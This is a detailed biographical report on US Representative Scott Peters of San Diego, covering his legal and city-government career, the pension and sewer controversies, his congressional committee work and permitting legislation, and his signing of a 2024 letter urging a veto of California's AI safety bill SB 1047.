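# Scott Peters: from San Diego lawyer and city official to US Representative

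## What did Scott Peters do in San Diego before he entered Congress?

Scott Peters spent about fifteen years as an environmental lawyer and twelve in city and port government before he entered Congress in January 2013, at 54. He is a Democrat who represents San Diego, California, in the US House of Representatives. He deals with AI policy mostly through his seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has authority over energy, health, telecommunications and much of consumer and technology law. In 2024 he joined a letter asking California's governor to veto an AI safety bill, and in 2026 he backed two federal proposals on advanced AI. That work concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which laws usually identify by the computing power or money spent on them. It also raises the question of federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same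 subject.

### Environmental lawyer

Peters graduated from Duke University in 1980, worked for a year as an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and earned his law degree from New York University in 1984. According to a profile in Voice of San Diego (2008), a local news site, he started as a tax lawyer at Dorsey & Whitney, a large Minneapolis firm, and found the work "dry". After a year he switched to environmental law, which he practiced for the rest of his legal career. In 1988 he moved to San Diego and joined the local office of Baker & McKenzie.

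Peters worked for San Diego County from 1991 to 1996 as a deputy county counsel, one of the lawyers who represent the county government. The Biographical Directory of the United States Congress, reprinted in Voteview's *PETERS, Scott (1958-)*, gives these dates, as does the Voice of San Diego profile, which was published before his 2008 election defeat. Accounts that place the job after that defeat are wrong.

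The county was then fighting its cities over trash. It had invested in a big recycling plant that wasn't getting enough garbage to cover its costs, so it tried to make the cities send all their trash there or pay much higher rates. Some agreed, but others, including Chula Vista and Coronado, went to court. Peters ran a team of six lawyers for the county and also defended its plan to expand a landfill in San Marcos. Both disputes ended in settlements. Dwight Worden, who opposed him in both, told Voice of San Diego that Peters was a tough litigator whose best skill was getting the county to see the limits of its case.

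In 1996 Peters left to open a small firm, Peters & Varco, with another environmental lawyer, Suzanne Varco. The best-documented case from this period is a Clean Water Act suit against Southwest Marine, which ran a large shipyard on San Diego Bay. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the local group San Diego Baykeeper and a private citizen sued under a section of the act that lets private parties enforce it. The company argued that such plaintiffs had no standing to seek civil penalties. The trial judge, Brewster (1998), refused to rule out penalties in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Southwest Marine*. Two months later, Brewster (1999) reconsidered the question in *Natural Resources Def. Council v. Southwest Marine* and reached the same conclusion.

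The shipyard received a $799,000 penalty and an injunction for failing to carry out its plans for controlling and monitoring stormwater pollution, according to the summary in ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Southwest Marine, Inc* (2000). Graber's opinion for a three-judge appeal panel, *Natural Resource Defense Council v. S.W. Marine*, upheld both in December 2000, the month Peters joined the city council. Peters can take only part of the credit, since he was one of five lawyers listed for the plaintiffs in 1998 and had wound down his practice by 1999.

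He also did unpaid legal work for the Sierra Club in the mid-1990s. Fred Maas, a Republican developer who sought the group's support for a project, said in NYU Law Magazine's *Experience Is Political* that Peters could "broker things among warring factions". Maas later crossed party lines to back him for Congress.

### The city council and the strong mayor

Peters ran for the San Diego City Council in 2000 in District 1, which includes La Jolla, Carmel Valley and University City. In the March primary he took 23.9%, behind the businesswoman Linda Davis at 32.4%, and reached the runoff by only 409 votes over the third-placed candidate. In November he beat Davis by 33,438 votes to 29,872, or 52.8% to 47.2%.

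His re-election was also difficult. In March 2004 he won 48.4% of the vote, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff against Phil Thalheimer, a Republican businessman. Lau (2004) noted in *Peters ready to rumble in District 1 runoff* that it was the first runoff involving a sitting council member in 15 years. Peters won the runoff by 38,087 votes to 31,535, or 54.7% to 45.3%.

On the same day, San Diego's voters passed Proposition F, which changed how the city governed itself. Under the old system, as described in the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2006) against the city by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock and bond sales, the mayor was one of nine council members, chaired the meetings, and had one vote and no veto. The council appointed a professional city manager, who prepared the budget and hired and fired most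 department heads. Proposition F abolished the manager's post and gave its powers to the mayor, who left the council and gained a veto. The eight remaining members became a separate legislature and needed someone to run it.

In April 2005 the council made Peters chairman of the committee in charge of the changeover to a strong-mayor system. Every council member except the mayor sat on it. According to Jennifer Vigil's *Peters to lead council's strong-mayor transition* (San Diego Union-Tribune, 2005), its first meetings covered the new budget and legislative analysts, the presiding officer, the council's committees and services to constituents. The work continued through the summer, and in July the mayor and two council members resigned.

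Sources disagree about when Peters became council president because his colleagues chose him unanimously on November 22, 2005, but the post began on January 1, 2006. Vigil (2005) reported both dates the day after the vote, in *Peters is named first president of City Council*. The City of San Diego's *The Special Closed Session Meeting Report* (2005), for a meeting on December 7, already lists him as "Council President Peters". In November 2006, Peters (2006) wrote in *Looking back at a historic first year* that his colleagues had elected him a year before and that he had taken office 11 months before. He held the post for three one-year terms, from the start of 2006 until he left the council in December 2008.

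The council president's power was mostly over the agenda. According to Voice of San Diego (2005), he scheduled votes, ran the meetings, sent proposals to committees, decided which items would pass without discussion, and nominated committee chairs, subject to the council's approval. He could not hire a department head or order a pothole filled, and a majority of the council could remove him at any time. The council as a whole had more leverage than the phrase "strong mayor" suggests. Overriding a veto took five votes, the same number needed to pass a measure, so any majority that held together could override the mayor. The council also got its own budget analyst, with a planned staff of eight, and no longer had to depend on the executive's numbers.

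Peters's own materials sometimes overstate his role in this. *Rep. Scott Peters (CA-52) Full Biography*, a sheet from his early years in the House, credits him with having "created" the new form of government. Voters created it, while Peters led the group that worked out how it would run and then became the first person to hold one of its two main jobs.

### The pension case and the sewers

The pension crisis was the worst episode of Peters's years on the council, though its origins predate him. In 1996 the city agreed to raise employees' pensions retroactively, which it couldn't afford, on the condition that the pension system accept less than the full yearly contribution. If the system's assets fell below 82.3% of its liabilities, the city would have to pay in more. Then investment returns dropped. During fiscal 2001, the ratio fell from 97.3% to 89.9%, and the unfunded liability rose from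 $69 million to $284 million. The city received these figures in February 2002. Later that year, Peters voted with the council majority to underfund the system.

Meanwhile, the city raised more than $260 million in five bond offerings in 2002 and 2003. According to the SEC, it failed to tell investors, among other things, that it expected the $284 million gap to reach about $2 billion by fiscal 2009. In November 2006 the SEC found that the city had committed securities fraud. San Diego settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to keep an independent consultant for three years (SEC, 2006).

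That order was against the city and made no finding against Peters personally. The five people the SEC charged were all former officials, and Peters, who was still in office, was not among them (SEC, 2008). His NYU profile says that he and his colleagues were "ultimately exonerated", but that goes too far, given the Kroll report's findings.

The council hired Kroll, a consulting firm, in February 2005 to evaluate earlier investigations (San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst, *Responses to Remedial Recommendations of the City of San Diego's Audit Committee*, 2006). After the SEC pressed for a thorough inquiry, the city turned the job over to an audit committee of Kroll representatives that included Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman. According to Voice of San Diego (2006), the committee's August 2006 report concluded that eight former officials had probably committed securities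 fraud with "wrongful intent", and that Peters and eight other current or former elected officials had been negligent in their duty to see that investors got accurate information.

Negligence is the lowest of three levels of fault in securities fraud, below recklessness and intent. City Attorney Mike Aguirre, Peters's chief antagonist, had argued for a finding of recklessness, and Voice of San Diego reported that he maintained that position after Kroll's findings came out.

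Kroll was much harsher about sewer charges. The city had kept rates that overcharged households and undercharged big industrial users, violating clean-water law and the terms of its government grants and loans. The consultants wrote that Peters, the mayor and four other members "knowingly and improperly caused the city to violate federal and state law", and that they had concealed it from the public. According to Voice of San Diego, the officials discussed the matter only in closed session, despite repeated efforts by one colleague, Donna Frye, to make it public. The city adopted lawful rates in 2004. This finding is the more awkward of the two for Peters, who had built his legal career on environmental cases and had helped sue a shipyard under the Clean Water Act.

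In his own defence, Peters told the Voice of San Diego in 2008 that he took responsibility for his votes, but that bad advice from the city's attorneys was partly to blame. He also argued that he had helped repair the damage. In a statement quoted in SDNews' *Councilman announces bid for city attorney's job*, he said that the city had stopped underfunding pensions, that employee concessions had cut the deficit by $350 million, and that the city's actuary now called the system sound. The repair seems to have been real, though Jerry Sanders, the Republican mayor, shares the credit, and it doesn't explain why Peters voted as he did in 2002. The city spent about $7 million defending officials in the affair, including $631,000 on Peters.

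Peters has said that San Diego averaged a sewage spill a day when he won his council seat and that spills fell by 80% during his two terms, which would be a drop from roughly 365 a year to about 73. His campaign still uses the 80% figure, and Scott Peters for Congress' *Meet Scott Peters* applies it to beach closure days as well. The campaign offers no yearly counts from the city to support the figure, so it is best read as a candidate's claim. Even if the figure is right, the reduction would be the work of the whole council and the city's wastewater staff.

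### Two state commissions

While on the council, Peters also held two state appointments. The first, his earliest post involving technology, was on the Commission on Tax Policy in the New Economy. Governor Gray Davis appointed him in 2001, the date given in his speaker biography for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The legislature had created the commission to determine how the internet and other new technologies were affecting California's tax revenues. It had nine voting members and no budget or paid staff of its own. Over two years, it held 17 hearings and heard more than 140 speakers.

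California taxed sales of goods in shops, but spending was moving to services and the internet. Californians who bought from out-of-state websites owed a "use tax" equal to the sales tax, but hardly anyone paid it, and the Supreme Court had barred states from requiring sellers to collect it if they had no physical presence in the state. The *Final Report* (2003) of the California Commission on Tax Policy in the New Economy recommended better collection of the use tax and a sales tax that covered more services at a lower rate. It also proposed shifting local governments from sales tax toward property tax, lowering the vote needed for special local taxes from two-thirds to 55%, and creating a state tax court. The members made no solid recommendation on telecommunications taxes because the industry was changing too fast and they didn't think they knew enough.

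The record gives only an outline of Peters's role on the commission. He testified to his fellow commissioners in February 2003, was the commissioner listed for a panel on local finance in San Francisco that September, and gave the welcome at the San Diego hearing in October. The commission published vote totals without names, but all nine members voted for the use-tax measure, the tax court and a package of state budget reforms, so Peters did too. Nobody voted to reassess commercial property periodically at market value; six members wanted further study and three voted no. The chairman's 2011 article in Fox and Hounds Daily, *The Answers to Our Financial Problems?*, nevertheless counted reassessment among the commission's proposals. The totals don't show how Peters voted on closer questions, such as the 55% threshold, which passed 6–3.

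Peters's second appointment came in 2002, when the Speaker of the State Assembly put him on the California Coastal Commission, which regulates development along the coast. A coalition of environmental groups scored his votes at 31% in 2002, 52% in 2003 and 40% in 2004, and in 2005 a new Speaker declined to reappoint him. Some of his early supporters in San Diego were also disappointed. Deborah Knight, a conservationist who had canvassed for him in his first campaign, told the Voice of San Diego in 2008 that he had led the council to "a number of very bad environmental decisions".

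### The 2008 defeat and the port

Term limits ended Peters's council career in 2008, and he ran for city attorney against Aguirre. Voice of San Diego (2008) wrote when the race began that the two men had made it clear they loathed each other. Aguirre attacked Peters for having been an inactive member of the state bar for more than seven years. Peters replied that his decisions as council president already affected 10,000 city employees and 1.3 million residents, so he could handle an office of 100 or 200 lawyers. He said he had learned from his mistakes in the pension affair. Judie Italiano, who led a city employees' union, accepted that and told KPBS (2008), the local public broadcaster, that he understood the issues better because "he's lived the nightmare of this whole mess".

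Peters finished third in the primary with 20.4% of the vote and missed the runoff. Jan Goldsmith, a Republican, led with 32.3%, and Aguirre came second with 28.9%.

About a month after Peters left office, he joined the board of the Port of San Diego in January 2009 as the city council's appointee. The port district manages the state-owned tidelands around San Diego Bay, which include some of the most valuable waterfront in the region. His fellow commissioners made him chairman for 2011. He named removing the South Bay Power Plant, on the Chula Vista bayfront, as one of his top priorities, and that year the board reached a deal with the plant's former operator to demolish it. The port also spent six months collecting the public's ideas for the waterfront between the airport and Seaport Village.

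His campaign says he cut $26 million in costs at the port without layoffs, but it doesn't give a breakdown of that figure either. Peters stayed on the board until 2012, the year he was elected to Congress.

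## How did he reach Congress, and which of his posts there bear on technology?

Peters won his seat in Congress in a very close election in 2012, kept it in another in 2014, and has won comfortably since. His influence over technology policy comes mainly from his seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which he joined in 2017. He also works on energy policy, including the power supply for data centers, through two centrist caucuses.

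### The elections

In 2012, while still a port commissioner, Peters ran for Congress in California's newly redrawn 52nd District against Brian Bilbray, the Republican incumbent. Under the state's rules, candidates of all parties run in one primary and the top two advance to the November election. Bilbray came first in June with 61,930 votes. Peters got 34,106, only 719 more than Lori Saldaña, a Democrat who had served in the State Assembly.

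Bilbray made San Diego's pension scandal a major issue in the general election. Peters lent his own campaign $1.25 million in the final month. The race was too close to call on election night, but Peters's small lead grew as officials counted the mail and provisional ballots, and Bilbray conceded on November 16. Peters won by 151,451 votes to 144,495, or 51.2% to 48.8%.

He then had to defend the seat in a district that favored Democrats mostly in presidential years, according to Roll Call's *Democrat Wins California House Contest*. His 2014 opponent was Carl DeMaio, a former city councilman whom national Republicans promoted as one of their best recruits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which usually backs Republicans, endorsed Peters, and he had the support of 100 political action committees that had backed Bilbray two years earlier.

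DeMaio led by 751 votes on election night. By Friday Peters was ahead by 4,491, and the Associated Press called the race for him. He won by 6,080 votes, 51.6% to 48.4%. Roll Call attributed the result to late news that two former campaign staffers had accused DeMaio of sexual harassment, which he denied. DeMaio had done well among people who voted early, before the story spread, and Peters won the later votes. This pattern fits Roll Call's explanation but doesn't prove it, since Peters had also gained from late-counted ballots in 2012.

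Peters won between 56.5% and 64.3% of the vote in the five elections from 2016 to 2024, moving to the 50th District in 2022 after another redistricting.

Peters led Republican Steve Cohen 48.2% to 39.8% in the June 2026 primary and kept the seat in November. *How Democrats took over San Diego's congressional delegation* (Horton, 2026) reported the day after the election that Democrats now hold all five of the San Diego area's seats. Democrats will also control the next House, according to a projection reported on election night in *Republicans lose 7 seats in US House, projecting Democratic takeover* (Boudreaux, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Peters will be in the majority for the first time in four years. The majority party chairs every House committee and decides which bills get a hearing.

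### His committees

In his first term, from 2013 to 2015, Peters sat on the Armed Services Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Armed Services writes the annual defense policy bill, which covers the Pentagon's research and its purchases of weapons and software. The Science committee oversees civilian research agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes technical standards. The committee can fund research and call for standards, but has little power over what companies sell.

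In his second term he stayed on Armed Services and left Science for Judiciary, which handles patents, copyright and antitrust law. He moved to Energy and Commerce in 2017 and later joined the Budget Committee. The official biography of Congressman Scott Peters lists both as his current assignments.

Energy and Commerce is the more important of the two for technology. It writes the laws that govern the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications. It also has authority over electricity, which data centers need in large amounts. The Budget Committee drafts a yearly plan for federal spending and revenue and has no direct authority over technology companies.

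A bill reaches Energy and Commerce when the Speaker of the House refers it there. Sometimes its sponsors have already published a discussion draft, a version released for comment before they formally introduce the bill. The committee's chair decides whether to take the bill up, and most bills go no further. If the chair acts, a subcommittee usually hears witnesses and then holds a markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on amendments. The full committee holds its own markup and votes on whether to send the bill to the House, with a tie counting as a defeat. For a major bill, the Rules Committee then proposes the terms of debate, called a rule, and the House votes on the rule before the bill.

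An ordinary member has the most leverage in a committee markup, where only a few dozen members vote and the majority may be small. Peters is well placed to use that leverage because he votes against his party more readily than most. A 2016 analysis put him among the House members most likely to do so, and his biography says National Journal ranked him the fourth most independent Democrat in Congress.

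### The 2021 drug-pricing vote

Peters used that leverage most effectively in September 2021, on a Democratic plan to let Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, negotiate the prices it pays for drugs. Democrats had put the plan in a much larger package of social and climate spending, part of which Energy and Commerce had to approve.

The committee had 32 Democrats and 26 Republicans, so the plan would have passed 31–27 if Peters had been the only Democrat to vote no. But Kurt Schrader of Oregon and Kathleen Rice of New York also voted no, and the plan failed on a 29–29 tie. If any one of the three had switched, it would have passed 30–28. Peters appears to have led the group.

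He argued that the plan would set prices so low that investors would stop funding new drugs. San Diego has a large biotechnology industry, so he was also defending local employers. He was willing to let Medicare negotiate in a small share of cases.

Critics pointed to his donors. OpenSecrets counted $860,465 in career contributions to his campaigns from drug companies' political committees and employees, the second-largest total from any industry. By mid-September 2021 he had received $88,550 from them for the 2022 election, more than any other House member or candidate. Critics also noted that he had supported a bill to lower drug costs in 2019. Republicans controlled the Senate then, so the bill had no chance of becoming law and costing the industry money.

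The donations don't show that Peters sold his vote, since a member from a biotech district would probably attract the industry's money and share its worries anyway. His change between 2019 and 2021 is harder to explain, because he could have made the same argument about investment in 2019.

The committee vote delayed the policy but did not stop it. The Ways and Means Committee, which shares authority over Medicare, approved the plan, and Democrats kept negotiating. In 2022 Congress passed a narrower version, limited to drugs that have been on the market for years without competition, and Peters voted for it. This version was closer than the plan his group blocked in 2021 to the limited negotiation the group had been willing to accept.

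### The New Democrat Coalition and the AI task forces

The New Democrat Coalition is a caucus of centrist, business-friendly House Democrats. It has no formal power over legislation, but its members often vote together and publish joint positions. Peters has served as a vice chair. In December 2026 he chaired its Environment, Climate, and Clean Energy Working Group, which his official biography lists under an older name.

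That job bears on AI through electricity policy. In a December 2026 statement, Peters and Nikki Budzinski, the coalition's next chair, said its energy framework calls for shifting grid costs so that consumers don't face higher prices because of new factories and data centers (New Democrat Coalition, 2026). The framework also calls for faster permits for power plants and transmission lines. These positions favor building the infrastructure that AI needs, provided that the companies pay for it.

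Peters has taken part in AI policy through his committee seat and by signing on to measures such as the 2024 letter against California's SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act of 2026. He has had less to do with the House's special bodies on AI. He was not among the 12 Democrats on the Bipartisan House AI Task Force of 2024. House Democrats have since set up their own AI commission, which his biography doesn't mention. Parts of that biography are years old, so the omission is only weak evidence that he isn't a member.

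### Cybersecurity, mergers and chips

Peters cast his first notable technology vote in April 2013, three months after he took office, when he voted for the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act. The bill would have let intelligence agencies and private companies share information about computer attacks. Supporters said companies could defend themselves better if they knew what the government knew. Civil liberties groups objected that the bill put too few limits on companies handing over customers' personal data and gave them broad protection from lawsuits. It passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

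He also sided with business in 2022, as one of 16 House Democrats who voted against the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act. The bill raised filing fees for very large mergers to give antitrust agencies more money, and it helped state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they chose. Large technology companies were among the likely targets of those cases.

Peters's best-known use of technology in the House came during the Democrats' sit-in over gun control in June 2016. The presiding Republican declared a recess, and the chamber's official cameras went off. Peters streamed the protest from his phone, and the television network C-SPAN broadcast his feed.

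In 2024 he backed the Building Chips in America Act, which became law that October. Congress had voted in 2022 to subsidize new semiconductor plants, but federal money can trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The 2024 law exempted some of the subsidized plants from this review. Supporters worried that reviews would delay construction for years, while some environmental groups objected that chip plants use a lot of water and toxic chemicals.

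Peters, a former environmental lawyer, thinks the country can't cut emissions without building a great deal, and that slow permits hold up clean projects along with dirty ones. He has applied this view most consistently to power lines. In September 2023 he introduced the BIG WIRES Act in the House, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, introduced it in the Senate. The regions of the US grid have fairly weak links between them, so one can run short of power while another has plenty to spare. The bill would have required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to set a minimum amount of electricity that neighboring regions must be able to send each other. It didn't pass as a separate bill.

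### The permitting law of December 2026

Much of this work went into the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* called it the biggest overhaul in decades of how the government approves energy and infrastructure projects. It covers power lines, pipelines, mines, and wind, solar and geothermal plants, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker by the public-lands advocacy group More Than Just Parks. The group opposed the bill, mainly arguing that it would speed up pipelines, mines and data centers and make their permits harder to challenge in court.

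In their statement for the New Democrat Coalition, Peters and Budzinski wrote that the law would also require data centers to pay for their own power and for the grid upgrades they need, instead of passing the cost on to households. They called these requirements "the toughest restrictions on data centers".

Peters had worked on permitting for more than a year in the Problem Solvers Caucus, a group of moderate Republicans and Democrats. He and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, led the working group that wrote its permitting framework, which the caucus endorsed in September 2025. By the caucus's own count, the bill reflected more than 95% of the framework's recommendations (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026), but this doesn't show that the senators who led the bill took those ideas from the framework. Peters said he had "helped craft" the bill, and his office, in *Peters Statement on Senate Passage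 of the Largest Energy and Infrastructure Bill* (2026), described central parts of it as drawing on his work. His role in the working group gives those claims some support, though Evans and four senators can make similar ones.

The Senate put the text of BAAJA into H.R. 2347, an unrelated House bill, and passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House Clerk's *Roll Call 332* (2026) therefore records the final vote under the title "Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act". *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands* (Groetzinger, 2026) reports that the Rules Committee sent the bill to the floor 8–5 on November 30. On December 1 the House adopted the rule by only 213–210. Peters and Budzinski said that New Democrats had united against the rule because they wanted votes on more amendments. A few hours later the House passed the bill 249–176.

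Peters voted for the bill, according to the member-by-member list in Incumbent's *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)*. He was joined by 45 other Democrats, 202 Republicans and one independent, while 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans voted no. With the same members voting, the bill needed only ten of its 46 Democratic votes to pass, so Peters's vote mattered far less than his vote on drug prices had. Any influence he had came earlier, while the bill was being developed.

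Peters was an unusual supporter of the bill in some ways. *The BAAJA Democrats* (Dunham, 2026) found that only 9% of House Democrats aged 65 or over voted yes, compared with 28% of younger ones, and that Democrats in safe seats mostly voted no. Peters is 68 and won the election before last by 28 points. All five of the party's elected House leaders also voted no. His caucus membership is a better guide to his vote. Of the 23 Democrats in the Problem Solvers Caucus, 17 supported the bill, compared with 7 of the 97 members of the Progressive Caucus.

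NPR's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) reported that environmentalists split over the permitting bill because it would speed up both clean energy and fossil fuel projects. Peters argued that it would lower both emissions and utility bills. Whether emissions fall will depend on which projects companies build with their faster permits, which the law doesn't determine.

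Tribal governments objected that the law limits their ability to protect sacred sites and cultural resources from development, according to Indianz.Com's *Roll Call* (2026). Mark Macarro, president of the National Congress of American Indians, said that Congress had acted "at the expense of Tribal Nations". Peters and Budzinski conceded that the bill "was not perfect" and promised to work with tribes, unions and the clean energy industry to fix its shortcomings. They can start in January, when their party takes over the House.

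## Why did he ask the governor to veto California's AI safety bill?

Peters doesn't appear to have explained publicly, in his own words, why he opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. On August 15, 2024, he and seven other California House Democrats signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support such a law, and that it would hurt open-source software and California's economy while doing little for public safety. Newsom vetoed the bill about six weeks later, for reasons that only partly matched theirs.

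### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as the use of AI to build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Wiener's office said such models would be substantially more powerful than any that existed at the time, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. A company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model (training it further for a new purpose) would have become responsible for the result.

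Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and disclose it to the public and the state attorney general. The plan would have had to cover testing for dangerous abilities and the conditions for shutting the model down, and the developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully and promptly, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. Developers could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. From January 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters, a California news site.

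The attorney general would have enforced these requirements. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, a first violation could have cost the company up to $10 million.

An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The AI company Anthropic asked for a change, and under the August text the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. Brookings, a think tank, judged that this significantly weakened the bill. Wiener also dropped the threat of perjury charges against developers who certified a model as reasonably safe and turned out to be wrong. He kept whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing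 cluster for researchers and startups.

An Assembly committee adopted these last amendments on August 15, the day the House members released their letter. The letter Peters signed was therefore about a tougher bill than the one that reached the governor.

### Peters's part in the letter

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, led the group. The other signers were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán, and Lou Correa. Government Technology described the signers it named as members of the Science Committee, but Peters had long since moved to Energy and Commerce.

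Lofgren had already made most of the arguments in her own letter to Wiener on August 7, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), and parts of the joint letter repeat it almost word for word. Khanna had also put out his own statement. News reports mention Peters only as a signer of the joint letter.

On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote a follow-up letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the State Assembly. They said that the amendments had improved the bill but that the legislature should still reject it, and that states should defer to Congress on the subject. Peters didn't sign this letter, but neither did anyone else besides Lofgren and Eshoo, so it is no evidence of what he thought of the amended bill. His signature on the first letter fits his habit of siding with business on technology, but it is an inference that this was his motive.

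### The arguments and the replies

Supporters of the bill answered in two letters. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied to Lofgren on August 11, four days before the joint letter. Her arguments were so similar to the joint letter's that most of his answers apply to both. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi replied to the joint letter a week after it came out and addressed Peters and the other signers by name. Gandhi was a vice president of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill.

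The members' most basic objection was that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. They added that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had yet to issue the guidance that companies would need. Gandhi replied that the bill didn't make companies follow NIST's guidance, and that NIST had published some in July. Wiener conceded that the guidance wasn't final, but pointed to a detailed draft.

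The members seem to have overstated this point, but they had a stronger related one, which was that nobody had a standard test for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a catastrophe. Supporters answered that the bill asked only for "reasonable care", which a company could take with whatever tests it had, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House they would do such testing. That is a decent answer, although companies wouldn't have known how much testing was enough until a court ruled on it.

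The members also thought the bill focused on the wrong dangers. They called it "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener explained that California's legislature usually handles such problems in separate bills, so it was not neglecting them. It had started the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He listed nine of those, including bills on election deepfakes and AI-generated child pornography. Newsom went on to sign 17 AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call.

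The word "hypothetical" is harder to dismiss. Wiener said the bill was aimed at catastrophes well short of human extinction, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the banking system. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Gandhi wrote that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. Most of Wiener and Gandhi's evidence came from tests and expert forecasts, so the members could fairly say that the catastrophes hadn't happened, but a law meant to prevent the first catastrophe has to be passed before it happens.

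According to Lofgren and Eshoo, the joint letter proposed that the federal government instead deal with weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. Neither reply addressed this proposal. Such controls might help against biological weapons, but they would do nothing about cyberattacks, which the bill also covered.

The members also wrote that it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products", and that certifying some outcomes could mean violating users' privacy. The bill required developers to test for dangerous abilities and take reasonable precautions, not to control users completely, and the amendments removed the threat of perjury charges from certification. The bill's supporters have the stronger argument here, at least for models that a company runs on its own computers.

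Open-source models, which anyone can download and change, are a harder case. The members argued that the bill would push developers to keep their best models closed. Lofgren had warned separately that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Wiener and Gandhi answered that the shutdown requirement applied only to models still in the developer's possession. Gandhi added that anyone who spent more than $10 million altering a model would take over responsibility for it.

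These replies resolve the shutdown problem but not the problem of models altered for less than $10 million. If someone altered an open model this way and caused a disaster with it, the original developer could still have had to show that it took reasonable care before releasing the model. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer who had done the proper safety tests could end up liable for another party's changes. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the bill would have given it some reason not to publish. That worry applied only to models above the $100 million threshold, which few open-source developers could afford to train.

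Finally, the members wrote that the bill "creates unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". They said companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California. Wiener and Gandhi pointed out that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, since it applied to any covered developer doing business in the state. Wiener added that people had wrongly made the same prediction about California's data privacy law.

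That is a good answer to the fear that companies would move away, but a weaker one to the fear that they would hold back products. Lofgren had noted in her own letter that Meta, Facebook's owner, had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Neither reply mentioned this example, even though Europe is a much bigger market than California.

### The veto

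The bill passed both houses of the legislature easily, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

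Newsom agreed with the members that regulation needed a firmer basis in evidence, and he too worried about holding back innovation. But he also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, whereas Lofgren and Eshoo had argued in August for deferring to Congress.

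The governor didn't mention the House members' letter in his veto message, and it is hard to tell how much the letter influenced him. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities had all lobbied the governor's office.

The letter's clearest effect was on other opponents of the bill. An opinion piece in The Guardian reported that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, first published the letter. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then cited it in a statement that the article called the bill's probable "death knell". In a copy of that statement on Longterm Wiki, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She named Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna but not Peters, who was among the "other House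 Members" she mentioned.

The same article suggested that money had motivated the letter. By its count, Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million in contributions from the technology industry, but it gave no figure for Peters. It also cited polls showing that most Californians supported the bill. Groups sympathetic to the bill had run or paid for those polls, but an opponent had helped to design one of them, which still showed 62% support.

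### Calls for Congress to act

The veto left the signers facing the question of what Congress would do instead. Gandhi had raised it in August, telling them that if they disliked state rules they should write federal ones, since Congress could always preempt California's law. Wiener had told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress hadn't passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". This was probably the supporters' strongest reply, because signing SB 1047 would not have stopped Congress from passing a better law later.

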